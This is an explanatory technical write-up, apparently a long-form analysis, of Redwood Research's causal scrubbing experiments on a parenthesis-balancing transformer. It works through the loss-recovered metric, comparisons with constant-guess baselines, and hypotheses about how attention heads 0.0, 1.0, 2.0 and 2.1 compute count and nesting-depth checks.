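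Redwood improved its hypotheses mainly by making them more specific or more accurate. To make a hypothesis more specific, Redwood explained the inside of a part it had treated as a single block, for example by tracing how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the result of the count test. This permits more swaps, so it usually raises the loss unless the added detail is exactly right. To make a hypothesis more accurate, Redwood replaced a feature with one closer to what the model computes, such as using the start-open count test instead of the equal-count test. This should lower the loss. Redwood also sometimes added a path that it had wrongly treated as unimportant, which permits fewer swaps and usually lowers the loss too, but leaves more of the model to explain.

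Redwood Research prefers more specific explanations, other things being equal, but didn't define how much specificity is worth a given loss in score. Researchers have to use their own judgment, so comparing two hypotheses is straightforward only when they differ in a single respect.

A more detailed interpretation also takes more computing time. The algorithm visits an important node once for every path from that node to the output, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Miller and colleagues left tree-based tests out of their experiments and described the approach as often intractable because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

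The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of Redwood's classifier, a path can go through either of two heads or skip both, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives six options. By this rough count, three layers give 6³, or 216 paths, even before separating the positions in the string. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the same count gives 26¹², or about 10¹⁷.

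We only need to follow the paths that a hypothesis names, so experiment 1a takes just four runs of the model per sample. Testing head 2.1 position by position requires up to 40 separate strings for that head alone. Redwood eventually released its software, but one reply in the discussion of *Causal Scrubbing* advised most people to write their own implementation because Redwood's was probably more trouble than it was worth.

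## Scoring a hypothesis by loss recovered

Each run of the scrubbed model gives one loss, and Redwood's researchers averaged 2,000 of these losses for every experiment on the classifier. In experiment 1a, the average was 0.52 nats. To make such numbers easier to compare, Chan and colleagues converted them into a percentage that they call loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − intact loss) / shuffled loss

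The intact loss is the model's ordinary loss, 0.0003 nats. The shuffled loss, 4.30 nats, is its loss after the researchers randomly reassign its outputs among the strings. For experiment 1a, the formula gives 1 − (0.52 − 0.0003)/4.30, or about 88%.

This is a simplified version of Redwood's general definition:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

The simplified formula leaves the intact loss out of the denominator. This makes no visible difference here because the intact loss is so small, but it would matter for a language model, whose intact loss is usually substantial. With an intact loss of 3 nats and a shuffled loss of 5, the simplified formula would score shuffled outputs at 60% instead of 0%.

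### The two ends of the scale

Chan and colleagues express both ends of the scale as trivial hypotheses, "everything matters" and "nothing matters". Each hypothesis represents the whole model as a single node, so no swaps happen inside it.

Experiment 0a tests the hypothesis that the model's output represents whether the string is balanced. Under this hypothesis, the output on one balanced string can replace the output on another, and likewise for unbalanced strings. The loss depends only on the output and the label, so these swaps leave the average loss at 0.0003 nats.

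The hypothesis in Experiment 0b includes no claim about the output, so any output can replace any other. The average loss rises to 4.30 nats (standard error 0.12), and accuracy falls to 61%.

With 26% balanced strings, a shuffled output still matches the label about 61.5% of the time, and in those cases it costs almost nothing. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the other 38.5%:

4.30 / 0.385 ≈ 11 nats for each wrong answer

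A loss of 11 nats means that the model gave the true label a probability of less than 1 in 50,000. The standard error is also consistent with each run having a loss of either zero or about 11 nats. With those proportions, the average of 2,000 runs should have a standard error of about 0.12, which is what Chan and colleagues report.

The gap between the model's original and shuffled losses is large mainly because the model is extremely confident. If a second classifier gave the same verdicts but never assigned more than 99% to either label, each wrong answer after shuffling would have a loss of 4.6 nats, and the shuffled loss would be only about 1.8 nats. The same scrubbed loss of 0.52 nats would then score 71% instead of 88%.

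### A constant guess scores 87%

The original write-up doesn't compare its results with the simplest possible predictor, one that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of "balanced". The average loss of this constant guess is

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573 nats

which is about 87% on the loss-recovered scale. One of the co-authors pointed out the problem in a comment on the published work, noting that the loss for the most complete hypothesis was worse than that of a constant model, "aka, a rock". The co-author apologised for the omission and said that the comparison should have been in the table of results.

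The table below adds it. Experiment 1b corrects 1a by using the start-open count test, and experiment 4 tests the most complete hypothesis.

| Source of the answers | Average loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model (0a) | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Experiment 1b | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| Experiment 1a | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| Constant guess of 26% | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
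| Experiment 4 | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs (0b) | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |

Only one of the hypotheses Redwood tested, 1b, clearly beats the constant guess. Experiment 1a and two experiments that trace the count test further back do slightly better than the guess, but none by more than about 1.3 standard errors. Every experiment that splits up the input to head 2.1 does worse than the guess.

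The scores are much lower if 0% is set at the loss of a constant guess. Experiment 1b then recovers about 48% of the loss instead of 93%, 1a about 9%, and experiment 4 about −113%. The order of the hypotheses stays the same, but most readers would take the lower score as weaker support for 1b's hypothesis.

### Why Redwood used shuffled outputs as zero

Redwood acknowledges in its description of the metric that shuffled outputs do worse than a calibrated guess made with no information. It still used them as the baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses. Someone with no idea why could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and causal scrubbing would test this proposal by shuffling the outputs. On this view, a hypothesis should get credit for any improvement over that baseline.

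The co-author who raised the constant guess also defended the 72% score, arguing that resampling preserves the variance of the activations even under a hypothesis designed to game the score. This model is also very confident. The scrubbed model therefore can't predict 26% on every string, and it incurs a high loss whenever the swaps lead it to the wrong answer. The co-author concluded that reducing the loss to 1.22 nats was still meaningful.

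The same comment proposed a way to separate the information in the scrubbed model's output from the model's confidence. A researcher would fit a new logit a·s + b, where s is the log-probability that the scrubbed model outputs, choosing a and b to minimise the loss. The co-author expected this to do much better than a constant guess, but didn't report trying it.

When a is zero, the correction produces a constant guess, so the best choice of a and b can't do worse than a constant guess on the data used for fitting. The published accuracy allows a rough estimate of how much better it would do. Suppose a researcher keeps only the scrubbed model's verdict in experiment 4 and replaces its confidence with the frequency at which that verdict is right. With 82% accuracy and 26% balanced strings, the loss would be at most about 0.47 nats, however the errors divide between the two labels. That is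 somewhat better than the 0.573 nats of a constant guess. Using the strength of the output as well might lower the loss further.

Tao Lin, another co-author, was not persuaded by the defence. Lin did not object to evaluations in which a model does worse than a constant guess, but thought the team shouldn't expect anyone else to care about "worse-than-rock numbers" without very extensive justification. Lin wanted this to include adversarial tests, in which someone tries to show that a hypothesis is wrong.

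Lin's objection seems right about how outsiders should read the percentages. The defence shows that a scrubbed model can contain useful information even when its loss is worse than a constant guess, but it doesn't show how much of a 72% score comes from that information. Some of the score comes from less confident mistakes. In experiment 4, the scrubbed model is wrong on 18% of runs. Even if these runs account for the entire loss, their average loss is only 1.22/0.18, or about 6.8 nats, compared with 11 after shuffling. If the mistakes were as confident as those after shuffling, the same accuracy would give a loss of about 2 nats and a score of 53%.

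The scrubbed model may make milder mistakes because the hypothesis is partly correct and preserves some of the evidence for the right answer. But combining activations from unrelated strings could also produce contradictory evidence that partly cancels out, making the model less confident for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The percentage of loss recovered does not distinguish between these two cases.

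### Accuracy as a second yardstick

Accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, so it largely avoids this problem. Every hypothesis Redwood tested has an accuracy between 82% and 91%, above the 74% that comes from always answering "unbalanced". Experiment 4 is therefore right more often than the constant guess, even though its loss is about twice as high. The scrubbed model makes fewer mistakes, but many of them add several nats each, whereas a wrong constant guess never adds much loss.

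These figures favour Redwood's account more than a comparison with the constant guess's loss does, but they are still modest for the complete hypothesis. Moving from 74% to 82% closes less than a third of the gap to the intact model's accuracy, and Experiment 1b, at 91%, closes about two thirds.

Accuracy counts a prediction as equally correct whether the model gives the right label a probability of 51% or 99.999%. A swap that destroys most of the evidence for the right label therefore won't affect accuracy as long as the predicted label stays the same. Loss is more sensitive to this damage, which is useful when comparing two similar hypotheses.

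Redwood warned against reading loss recovered literally, calling the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treating it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. The percentage is negative if the scrubbed model does worse than shuffled outputs, and it exceeds 100% if the scrubbed model does better than the intact one. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains 93% of the computation. In later discussion of the method's main write-up, one of Redwood Research's authors said that measures of an explanation's faithfulness no longer seemed very important.

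Comparisons between hypotheses are more reliable, because they all use the same endpoints for the scale. But the standard errors of the scrubbed losses correspond to roughly 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points of loss recovered, so a gap of a point or two between experiments is weak evidence that one hypothesis is better.

### Comparing average losses or individual outputs

Loss recovered compares the average loss of the intact model with that of the scrubbed model. An alternative is to compare the two models' outputs on each string and then average the differences. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* asked why Redwood hadn't done this, for instance by measuring the divergence between the two output distributions. Comparing outputs on each string would reveal differences that average loss can hide, since two networks can have the same average loss and still give very different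 answers.

A hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss even when scrubbing turns the network into a different function. A reader of Redwood's appendix on the method gave the example of a network that has learned to output sin x but is tested on unusual data where the correct answer is always zero. Its mean squared error over a full cycle is 1/2. A scrubbed network that outputs cos x would have the same error, so the hypothesis would score 100%.

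Redwood replied that the researcher had chosen the wrong quantity to explain. Someone who wants to know why the network outputs sin x should measure how far its output is from sin x, which causal scrubbing allows. The reader answered that this helps only a researcher who already knows what function the network computes, and suggested requiring both a similar loss and similar outputs.

That would reject more false hypotheses, as Redwood's side acknowledged, but some would still pass. Suppose a network computes sin x + sin x − sin x using three components. An explanation with just one component computing sin x would match every output while missing the other two, which cancel out.

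The main argument for average loss is that some of a network's behaviour is noise. Redwood pointed out that a randomly initialised network gives some particular output on every input, so under a metric that compared full input-output behaviour, a hypothesis would have to explain those outputs even though the network does nothing interesting. One reply in the discussion of *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* applied the same point to trained models. A researcher may want to know why a model performs well on test data in order to predict whether it will perform well on new data. If interference between features adds random errors to the outputs, an explanation that doesn't reproduce those errors will score badly on divergence but may still identify the mechanism behind the model's good performance.

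This is a good reason not to demand a perfect match on every input. But an average can hide gains on some examples that offset losses on others. Redwood's researchers disagreed about the choice, and a commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* described the section of the appendix defending it as "rather controversial even among the authors". Some at Redwood later began looking at losses on individual samples too.

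For the parenthesis classifier, the choice probably makes little difference to the scores. The intact model gives the correct label a probability very close to 1 on almost every string, so comparing the scrubbed output with the intact model's output on the reference input is nearly the same as comparing it with the true label. There is also almost no room for offsetting gains, because the intact loss is only 0.0003 nats and a loss can't fall below zero.

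The average loss doesn't show which strings the scrubbed model gets wrong. A loss of 0.52 nats could come from moderate uncertainty on every string or from confident mistakes on a small group, and the two cases would require different changes to the hypothesis. For some experiments, Chan and colleagues therefore also reported the loss separately for balanced and unbalanced reference inputs.

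## Testing the count check and tracing it to its source

Experiment 1a assigns the plain equal-count test to heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the horizon test to head 2.1. Its loss averaged 0.52 nats, with 1.31 when the reference input was balanced and 0.25 when it was unbalanced. Always predicting a 26% chance of "balanced" would give losses of 1.35 and 0.30, so experiment 1a does only slightly better than a constant guess on either label.

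Some of this bias towards "unbalanced" comes from the task. If the reference is unbalanced, a strong sign of failure from any one head can be enough to produce the right answer. If it is balanced, the right answer requires that none of the three heads gives such a sign, even though each takes its output from a different string. The other seven terms come from a random string, which is unbalanced about three times in four.

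### Adding the first parenthesis

Chan and colleagues already had reason to think the plain equal-count test was the wrong feature. In the attribution plot, head 2.0 pushed many strings with equal counts towards "unbalanced". When they coloured the points by first character, they found that these strings started with a close parenthesis. The start-open count test separated head 2.0's outputs more cleanly, and the results for head 1.0 were similar.

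Experiment 1b therefore replaces the equal-count test with the start-open count test and leaves the rest of 1a alone. The two tests disagree only on strings such as `)(()`, which have equal counts but a closed start. The replacement changes the sampling in two ways:

- When the reference is balanced, heads 1.0 and 2.0 can no longer receive closed-start strings with equal counts. If the heads respond to a closed start, these strings were adding false evidence of imbalance in 1a, and removing them should lower the loss on balanced references. Chan and colleagues expected this from the plot.
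- When the reference has unequal counts, the two heads can now receive closed-start strings with equal counts. If the heads ignore the first parenthesis, they will treat these strings as passing, and the loss on unbalanced references should rise. The plot gave no clear prediction here. The strings did produce some evidence of imbalance, but perhaps less than strings with unequal counts.

| | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b |
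|---|---|---|
| Loss on balanced references | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| Loss on unbalanced references | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Average loss | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| Loss recovered | 88% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 91% |

The average loss fell by 0.22 nats, more than four standard errors. About three quarters of the improvement came from balanced references, as predicted, and the loss on unbalanced references didn't rise, despite concern that it would. This is good evidence that the heads respond to the first parenthesis.

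By a rough calculation, a small group of strings could have this effect. Suppose each unbalanced string is 40 parentheses chosen by coin flips. In 1a, about 13% of the strings drawn for each of the two heads on a balanced reference would then have a closed start. At least one of the heads would receive such a string in about a quarter of the runs. To account for the whole improvement on balanced references, the loss in those runs would need to be about 2.6 nats higher than in the others, which is well below the 11 nats of loss from the intact model's wrong answers after shuffling.

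The small fall on unbalanced references probably has a different cause. In 1a, a reference such as `)(()` passes the equal-count test, so heads 1.0 and 2.0 must receive strings with equal counts, most of which are balanced. Head 2.1 then has to reject the string almost alone. In 1b, the same reference fails the start-open count test, so all three heads receive strings that fail their tests. But Chan and colleagues give no standard errors for the separate labels, and some of the 0.07-nat difference may be noise.

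Even with the better feature, the loss on balanced references is 0.65 nats. Strings that fail only the horizon test probably contribute to this loss. They pass the start-open count test, so under 1b they are interchangeable with balanced strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0, but the attribution plot shows head 2.0 pushing about half of them towards "unbalanced". Under the same coin-flip assumption, they make up about 14% of the strings that each head can receive when the reference is balanced.

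### Why experiment 1a gave no warning

The results are clearly better for 1b than for 1a. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who had run only 1a would have had no clear sign that the feature needed correcting. A score of 88% isn't obviously bad, and nobody knows what score a correct hypothesis of this specificity should get.

The error is hard to see because the two tests nearly always agree. If each parenthesis in the unbalanced strings is chosen at random with equal odds, the tests give the same result on about 95% of the dataset at length 40 and about 90% at length 10. Redwood Research lists this as a general limitation: if two features are highly correlated, causal scrubbing won't reveal that a researcher has mistaken a detector of one for a detector of the other. It calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partially correct. How much the mistake matters depends on what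 the explanation is for. An explanation that is wrong only about strings like `)(()` may be fine for predicting average loss but useless for finding inputs the model misclassifies.

Two features that agree on every string in the dataset will always get the same score. All the random strings have an even number of parentheses, so their open and close counts can't differ by exactly one. "The counts are equal" and "the counts differ by at most one" are therefore the same test on this data, although they disagree on strings whose counts differ by exactly one, such as `(()`. The classifier was also trained on odd-length strings, but these experiments can't show which version it learned.

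Causal scrubbing does better when the competing features are less correlated. In *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, researchers built a small program that added four random digits in a known order, then scored all 24 hypotheses about the order. The correct one had a loss of 0, against 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits didn't change the loss, since their sum stays the same, but the loss rose as hypotheses got more of the intermediate sums wrong. Because the digits were random, a wrong partial sum was a poor substitute for the right one, whereas a wrong feature in the parenthesis data can be a very good substitute.

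Chan and colleagues suggest running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed. For 1a, a researcher could fix the reference and every other draw, then run the model twice, once with head 2.0's output on the reference and once with its output on a permitted string. Sorting the pairs by how much the loss rises would show which strings raise it most. If most of those strings were closed-start when the reference was balanced, the researcher could easily guess the missing condition.

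This method reveals clues in individual runs that are lost in the average, but the researcher still has to recognise what the harmful strings have in common. That is easy when the shared feature is a closing parenthesis at the start, and might be hard when it is something nobody has thought of. Chan and colleagues expected all their claims to be highly correlated with the truth but to miss some detail of the model's exact boundaries.

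A researcher can also add many more strings like `)(()` to the dataset, which would penalise the plain equal-count test more heavily. Causal scrubbing can use only the examples in its dataset, but strings of parentheses are much easier to produce than suitable web text. Redwood Research notes that web text probably contains just one passage with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname after each. The drawback of changing the dataset is that the researcher would then be explaining a slightly different behaviour, the average loss on the new dataset.

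### Following the count test back to head 0.0

Experiment 1b treats everything before heads 1.0 and 2.0 as a single block. Experiment 2a tests the more specific hypothesis that only two parts of that block matter to these heads, the output of head 0.0 and the embedding, both at position 1. The output of head 0.0 should determine the result of the start-open count test, and the embedding shows whether the first parenthesis is open.

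The hypothesis leaves open how these two pieces of information reach the later heads. It includes indirect effects, so head 0.0's output can pass through the MLPs first. For the embedding, Chan and colleagues exclude paths through the layer 0 attention heads, presumably because head 0.0's output depends on the embedding.

The table lists which strings must agree, and on what. x_0.0→1.0 is the string that supplies head 0.0's output to head 1.0, and x_emb→1.0 is the string that supplies the embedding to head 1.0.

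| String | Has to agree with | On what |
|---|---|---|
| x_2.1 | the reference input | the horizon test |
| x_1.0 | the reference input | the start-open count test |
| x_2.0 | the reference input | the start-open count test |
| x_0.0→1.0 | x_1.0 | the start-open count test |
| x_0.0→2.0 | x_2.0 | the start-open count test |
| x_emb→1.0 | x_1.0 | whether the first parenthesis is open |
| x_emb→2.0 | x_2.0 | whether the first parenthesis is open |

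The strings x_1.0 and x_2.0 are used only to choose the strings further back, and the model never runs on them. It does run on the other five strings in the table, and on five random strings for the parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis, so a single prediction combines pieces of computation from ten strings. The strings need not agree in any other way. For example, if the reference is balanced, x_emb→1.0 can be `((((`, since only its first character matters.

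The loss was 0.55 ± 0.04 nats (88% recovered), and the accuracy was 87%. Because 2a adds detail to 1b's hypothesis, the useful comparison is with 1b, although the percentage of loss recovered matches 1a's. The loss was 0.25 nats higher than 1b's, or about five standard errors, so the extra detail is wrong or incomplete somewhere. Chan and colleagues still consider the result evidence that the hypothesis is a reasonable approximation of the circuit.

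They think some of the increase comes from head 1.1, which may signal some horizon failures to head 2.0. Experiment 2a treats this path as unimportant, so any such signal comes from a random string. Under the coin-flip assumption, about two thirds of random strings fail the horizon test, so head 2.0 will often receive a false failure signal when the reference is balanced.

The matching rule for head 0.0 may also add to the loss. In the informal account, head 0.0 supplies the open proportion and the embedding supplies the first parenthesis, so it would be natural to match head 0.0's string on the plain equal-count test. Experiment 2a instead matches it on the start-open count test. If x_1.0 is `((((`, which fails that test, the string for head 0.0 only has to fail too, so it can be `)(()`, whose open proportion is 0.5. The string for the embedding has to start with an open parenthesis. Head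 1.0 then receives a proportion of 0.5 and an open start, as it would from a passing string, although the hypothesis predicts a fail.

These contradictory draws are uncommon. Among coin-flip strings of length 40 that fail the start-open count test, about 7% have equal counts. Head 2.1 will usually reject the string anyway, so the damage is probably small. It could be even smaller if head 0.0's output at position 1 also carries some information about the first parenthesis.

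### Does head 0.0 matter at all?

A score of 88% could be misleading if head 0.0 contributes nothing along these paths. Chan and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment with head 0.0's output taken from a random string that no longer had to agree on any test. This control recovered 84% of the loss, which corresponds to about 0.69 nats. They call the drop from 88% significant and conclude that the head matters.

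The conclusion is probably right, but the margin is small. The control has no reported standard error. If it is about 0.05, as in the other experiments with a similar loss, the difference of 0.14 nats is a little over two standard errors.

The control is also a better baseline for judging 2a than shuffled outputs are. The loss is 0.30 when all the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 are kept intact within a single string, as in 1b, and 0.69 when only the embedding is preserved. Adding the claim about head 0.0 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.55, which closes only about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap must come from paths that the hypothesis omits, imprecise matching, or the side effects of combining more strings.

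The overlap between the tests explains much of the control's high score. Most unbalanced strings fail both the horizon test and the start-open count test, so head 2.1 can reject them on its own. The embedding also still indicates whether the first parenthesis is open. Finally, a random string for head 0.0 fails the start-open count test about 70% of the time, which is the right signal for most unbalanced references.

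The result on balanced references is harder to explain. For these, head 0.0 gives each later head a signal from a failing string about 70% of the time, so most answers should be wrong if that signal decides the outcome. Yet even if balanced references accounted for the control's entire loss, their average loss would be about 2.7 nats. At most about a quarter of them could then have mistakes as confident as those after shuffling, which average 11 nats each. Either many of the mistakes were less confident, as is common in the scrubbed models, or heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend on head 0.0 less than the account suggests. Chan and colleagues don't report the control's accuracy or its loss on each label, which would help distinguish these explanations.

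### How head 0.0 computes the open proportion

The case for head 0.0 also rests on a direct analysis of its weights and attention. First-layer heads are easier to analyze this way than later ones because the residual stream they read contains only embeddings. The attention score between two positions therefore depends only on the token and position of the query and the token and position of the key. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights.

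When the query is an open parenthesis, the score is almost the same whether the key is open or closed. Its attention pattern therefore depends almost entirely on its position and the length of the string. The pattern matches the roughly even spread in the informal account, apart from some attention to earlier positions. That attention matters more for the horizon test.

This independence makes the head's output a proportion. If the head gave more weight to open parentheses than to close ones, its average would overstate the proportion that were open.

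The analysis doesn't establish the same thing for queries at a close parenthesis, but this matters little for the count test. The query at position 1 is the first parenthesis of the string, and a string that starts with a close parenthesis is unbalanced whatever the proportion. The gap also matters little for the horizon test, because a scan from the right can first take the depth below zero only at an open parenthesis.

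The next step is to work out what the head writes for each parenthesis it attends to. For a token t at position j, this is

h_t,j = W_O (W_V · LN(emb_t,j) + b_V)

where emb_t,j is the embedding, LN is the layer norm, W_V and b_V are the head's learned value weights and bias, and W_O is its output matrix. The head's output is the average of these vectors, weighted by attention.

Chan and colleagues found that the vector depends strongly on whether the parenthesis is open or closed and very little on its position. They averaged over positions to get one vector for open parentheses, h_open, and one for close parentheses, h_close. They then compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for exactly opposite directions. Every open vector had a similarity of at least 0.994 with h_open, and every close vector had at least 0.995 with h_close. The similarity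 between h_open and h_close was −0.995, so they were within about 6 degrees of exactly opposite.

The formula for the head's output follows from these two facts. With perfectly even attention, each of the n − i + 1 parentheses from position i onwards gets a weight of 1/(n − i + 1). A share p_i of them are open, so

output_i ≈ p_i · h_open + (1 − p_i) · h_close

Now let m be the midpoint of the two vectors, (h_open + h_close)/2, and let u be half their difference, (h_open − h_close)/2. Since h_open = m + u and h_close = m − u, the output becomes

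output_i ≈ m + (2p_i − 1) · u

The midpoint m is the same for every string, so only the second term carries information. Chan and colleagues use this term as their prediction:

φ(p_i) = (2p_i − 1) · (h_open − h_close)/2

φ equals u if every later parenthesis is open, −u if every one is closed, and zero if the counts are equal. If 3/4 are open, φ is u/2. φ also equals −u times the nesting depth divided by the number of parentheses, so the head writes a scaled version of the running count along a single line in the residual stream.

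Leaving out m doesn't affect the swapping test. The constant m becomes part of the error term, and because it is the same for every string, swapping the error terms of two strings leaves it unchanged. Leaving it out would be a problem if the aim were to reproduce the head's output exactly, since m might not be close to zero. The cosine shows that the vectors point in opposite directions but not that they have equal lengths.

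The formula also shows why the MLPs have to process φ nonlinearly before heads 1.0 and 2.0 can carry a pass-or-fail result. A string passes the equal-count test only if φ is zero, and fails if φ points either way along the line. No linear function of φ can separate zero from values on both sides of it. In a string of 40 parentheses, the smallest imbalance is 21 of one kind and 19 of the other, so the MLPs have to distinguish a φ of only 0.05u in either direction from zero.

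The derivation ignores attention to the BEGIN and END tokens, which Chan and colleagues say has no noticeable effect on the output. They also saw imperfections in the attention pattern and expect these to explain some of the model's errors.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), a study of models trained on bracket strings, found that attention patterns can reveal a model's algorithm even when the implementation doesn't use them. So even a very accurate description of head 0.0's output wouldn't show whether the later heads depend on φ.

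### Keeping the prediction and scrambling the rest

Experiment 2b tests this by splitting head 0.0's output at position 1 into φ(p_1) and an error term, the residual. As in 2a, φ(p_1) must come from a string that agrees on the start-open count test, but the residual can come from any string.

Scrambling the residual made almost no difference. Accuracy stayed at 87%. The write-up's summary table gives a loss of 0.53 ± 0.04 nats (88% of the loss recovered), while the text gives 0.56 (87%). Both are within one standard error of the 0.55 in experiment 2a. Chan and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy between the table and the text, which may come from separate runs.

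The scrubbing test is quite demanding for balanced references. Every string that passes the start-open count test has an open proportion of 0.5, so its φ is exactly zero. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 therefore receive only the residual of a random string from head 0.0, and about 70% of random strings fail the count test. If those residuals strongly indicated failure, the scrubbed model would do worse on balanced strings than it did in 2a. The unchanged loss suggests that φ captures most of that information.

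However, even a complete failure in 2b would have given a loss of only about 0.69. If φ were a useless prediction that was zero for every string, the residual would be head 0.0's entire output, and the experiment would be essentially the same as the random-output control. The actual loss of 0.53 or 0.56 is only about two or two and a half standard errors lower, assuming again that the control's standard error is about 0.05. This supports the claim that the important information lies along one direction, but less firmly than the near-identical scores for 2a and 2b might suggest.

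As Chan and colleagues point out, the result also can't confirm that head 0.0 computes the right proportion for each string. If the head's output corresponded to a somewhat different proportion, the start-open count test would group some strings wrongly, and that would already have raised the loss in 2a. Finding about the same loss in 2b therefore gives no further reason to trust the values of p_1, though it does add evidence about how the head writes them.

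It also doesn't show whether later layers use the size of an imbalance. All failing strings are interchangeable in 2b, so the prediction for a string with 21 open parentheses out of 40 can replace the prediction for one with 40 out of 40. To test whether size matters, a researcher might want to swap only strings with similar proportions of open parentheses. Ordinary causal scrubbing doesn't allow this, because it treats two strings as different unless they have exactly the same value of a feature. Redwood Research had worked a little on a generalised version that makes some swaps more likely than others, but it still had conceptual problems, including how to combine two hypotheses.

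Chan and colleagues didn't use causal scrubbing to test their more detailed claims about how head 0.0 computes the proportion, such as that it attends evenly to later positions. They also didn't test how the MLPs turn φ into a pass or a fail, though they thought this would be possible down to individual neurons.

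## Testing the nesting-depth check at each position

In experiment 1b, head 2.1 gets its whole input from a single string, which has to match the reference only in whether it passes the horizon test as a whole. Redwood's account also implies that head 2.1 uses only whether each position passes or fails. Experiment 3a tests this claim and leaves heads 1.0 and 2.0 as they were in 1b.

### One string for each position

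The sampling begins as in 1b, with a string x_2.1 that agrees with the reference on the horizon test. The model no longer runs on this string, which now serves only to fix a length n and a pattern of passes and fails. Chan and colleagues then draw a separate string for each of the n positions. The string for position i supplies the residual stream at that position, just before layer 2, and must meet two conditions:

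- It gives the same result as x_2.1 on the horizon test at position i.
- It has at least i parentheses.

Without the length condition, head 2.1 could receive an END token in the middle of its input, or several END tokens. Chan and colleagues didn't want to make claims about such unfamiliar inputs. They thought a weaker condition might be enough, but didn't try one.

Suppose the reference is balanced and x_2.1 is `()))`, which passes the horizon test at all four positions. The draws might then be:

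| Position | What the string must do | Example draw | Where the draw fails the horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass at position 1 | `())(` | position 4 |
| 2 | pass at position 2 | `()))((` | positions 4 to 6 |
| 3 | pass at position 3 | `((()` | positions 1 and 2 |
| 4 | pass at position 4 | `(((())` | positions 1 and 2 |
| 5 (END) | have four parentheses, the last one closed | `))))` | nowhere |

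All five strings are unbalanced, and four of them fail the horizon test at some position. If the hypothesis is right, head 2.1 should still respond to the mixture as it would to a balanced string, because each position comes from a string that passes the test at that position.

### What the END token carries

The condition on the END token came from a simpler experiment. Chan and colleagues swapped the input to head 2.1 at one position at a time, then looked for patterns in the strings on which the scrubbed model had a high loss. They found that the residual stream at the END token carries some information about the last parenthesis, which is relevant to the horizon test because a string that ends in an open parenthesis always fails it.

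They therefore allowed swaps between END tokens only when the two strings had the same last parenthesis. The strings also had to have the same length, so that the END token stayed at position n + 1. Adding the last parenthesis to the hypothesis lowered the loss by about two standard errors. If they meant the standard error of 3a, the drop is about 0.12 nats, or 3 percentage points of loss recovered.

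Two standard errors isn't much, especially for a change that the researchers chose after looking at high-loss examples. But swapping one position at a time seems a good way to find such omissions. A full run of 3a can change 41 positions at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a high loss.

### Many chances for a false alarm

Even with the END condition, the loss in 3a was 0.97 ± 0.06 nats, compared with 0.30 in 1b. That is 77% of the loss recovered, with 85% accuracy. On balanced references, the loss rose from 0.65 to 3.61 nats. Always assigning a 26% probability to "balanced" would have given a loss of only 1.35 nats on these references.

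The write-up doesn't give the loss on unbalanced references, but it follows from the other figures:

(0.97 − 0.26 × 3.61) / 0.74 ≈ 0.04 nats

This estimate is sensitive to the exact share of balanced references, and would be 0.09 if the share were 25% instead of 26%. Both values are lower than the 0.18 in 1b, but the improvement is not evidence for the hypothesis. If the swaps make head 2.1 signal a failure that isn't there, the verdict moves towards "unbalanced", which happens to be correct for these references.

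Chan and colleagues explain the high loss on balanced references by the nature of the test. Head 2.1 looks for a failure anywhere, so one misleading position can be enough to change the verdict. Suppose 2% of the strings permitted at each position raise a false alarm, meaning that they pass the horizon test there but still make head 2.1 signal a failure. The 2% is invented. With 40 independent draws, the probability of at least one false alarm is

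1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

A rate of 0.5% would give 18%, and a rate of 5% would give 87%. Shorter strings are less likely to have a false alarm because they have fewer positions. At a rate of 2%, a string of 20 parentheses would have one about a third of the time.

The false-alarm rate per position may be close to 2%. The scrubbed model is wrong on 15% of runs, and the losses suggest that most of these have balanced references. If all of them did, the model would reject about 58% of balanced references. For strings of 40 parentheses, a false-alarm rate of 2.1% per position would produce this. The real rate could be higher, since many strings are shorter, or lower, since some of the mistakes come from the swaps in other heads.

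The per-position claim could therefore be right about the great majority of permitted strings and still score 77%. Experiment 1b is a less strict test because all of head 2.1's input comes from one string. When the reference is balanced, that string passes the check at every position, and only one draw can go wrong.

Any network that checks a condition at every position and rejects on a single failure has this weakness. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, describes a two-layer network for the same task that reads from left to right. The first attention layer computes the nesting depth divided by the number of parentheses so far, and an MLP turns any negative value into a positive error. The second attention layer averages these errors with equal weight. The string is balanced only if the average error and the final depth are both exactly zero.

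Even averaging works here only because the arithmetic is exact. In a string of 40 parentheses made of 19 copies of `()` followed by `)(`, the only negative depth is −1, at position 39. The error there is 1/39, so the average error is 1/1,560, or about 0.0006. A trained network with any noise in its activations would probably miss such a small signal. In Redwood's account, head 2.1 avoids the problem by attending mostly to the positions that failed. However, the head would also attend mostly to a position wrongly marked as failed.

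### Allowing for attention to earlier positions

Some false alarms occur because head 0.0 also spreads some attention fairly evenly over earlier positions, which the open proportion p_i ignores.

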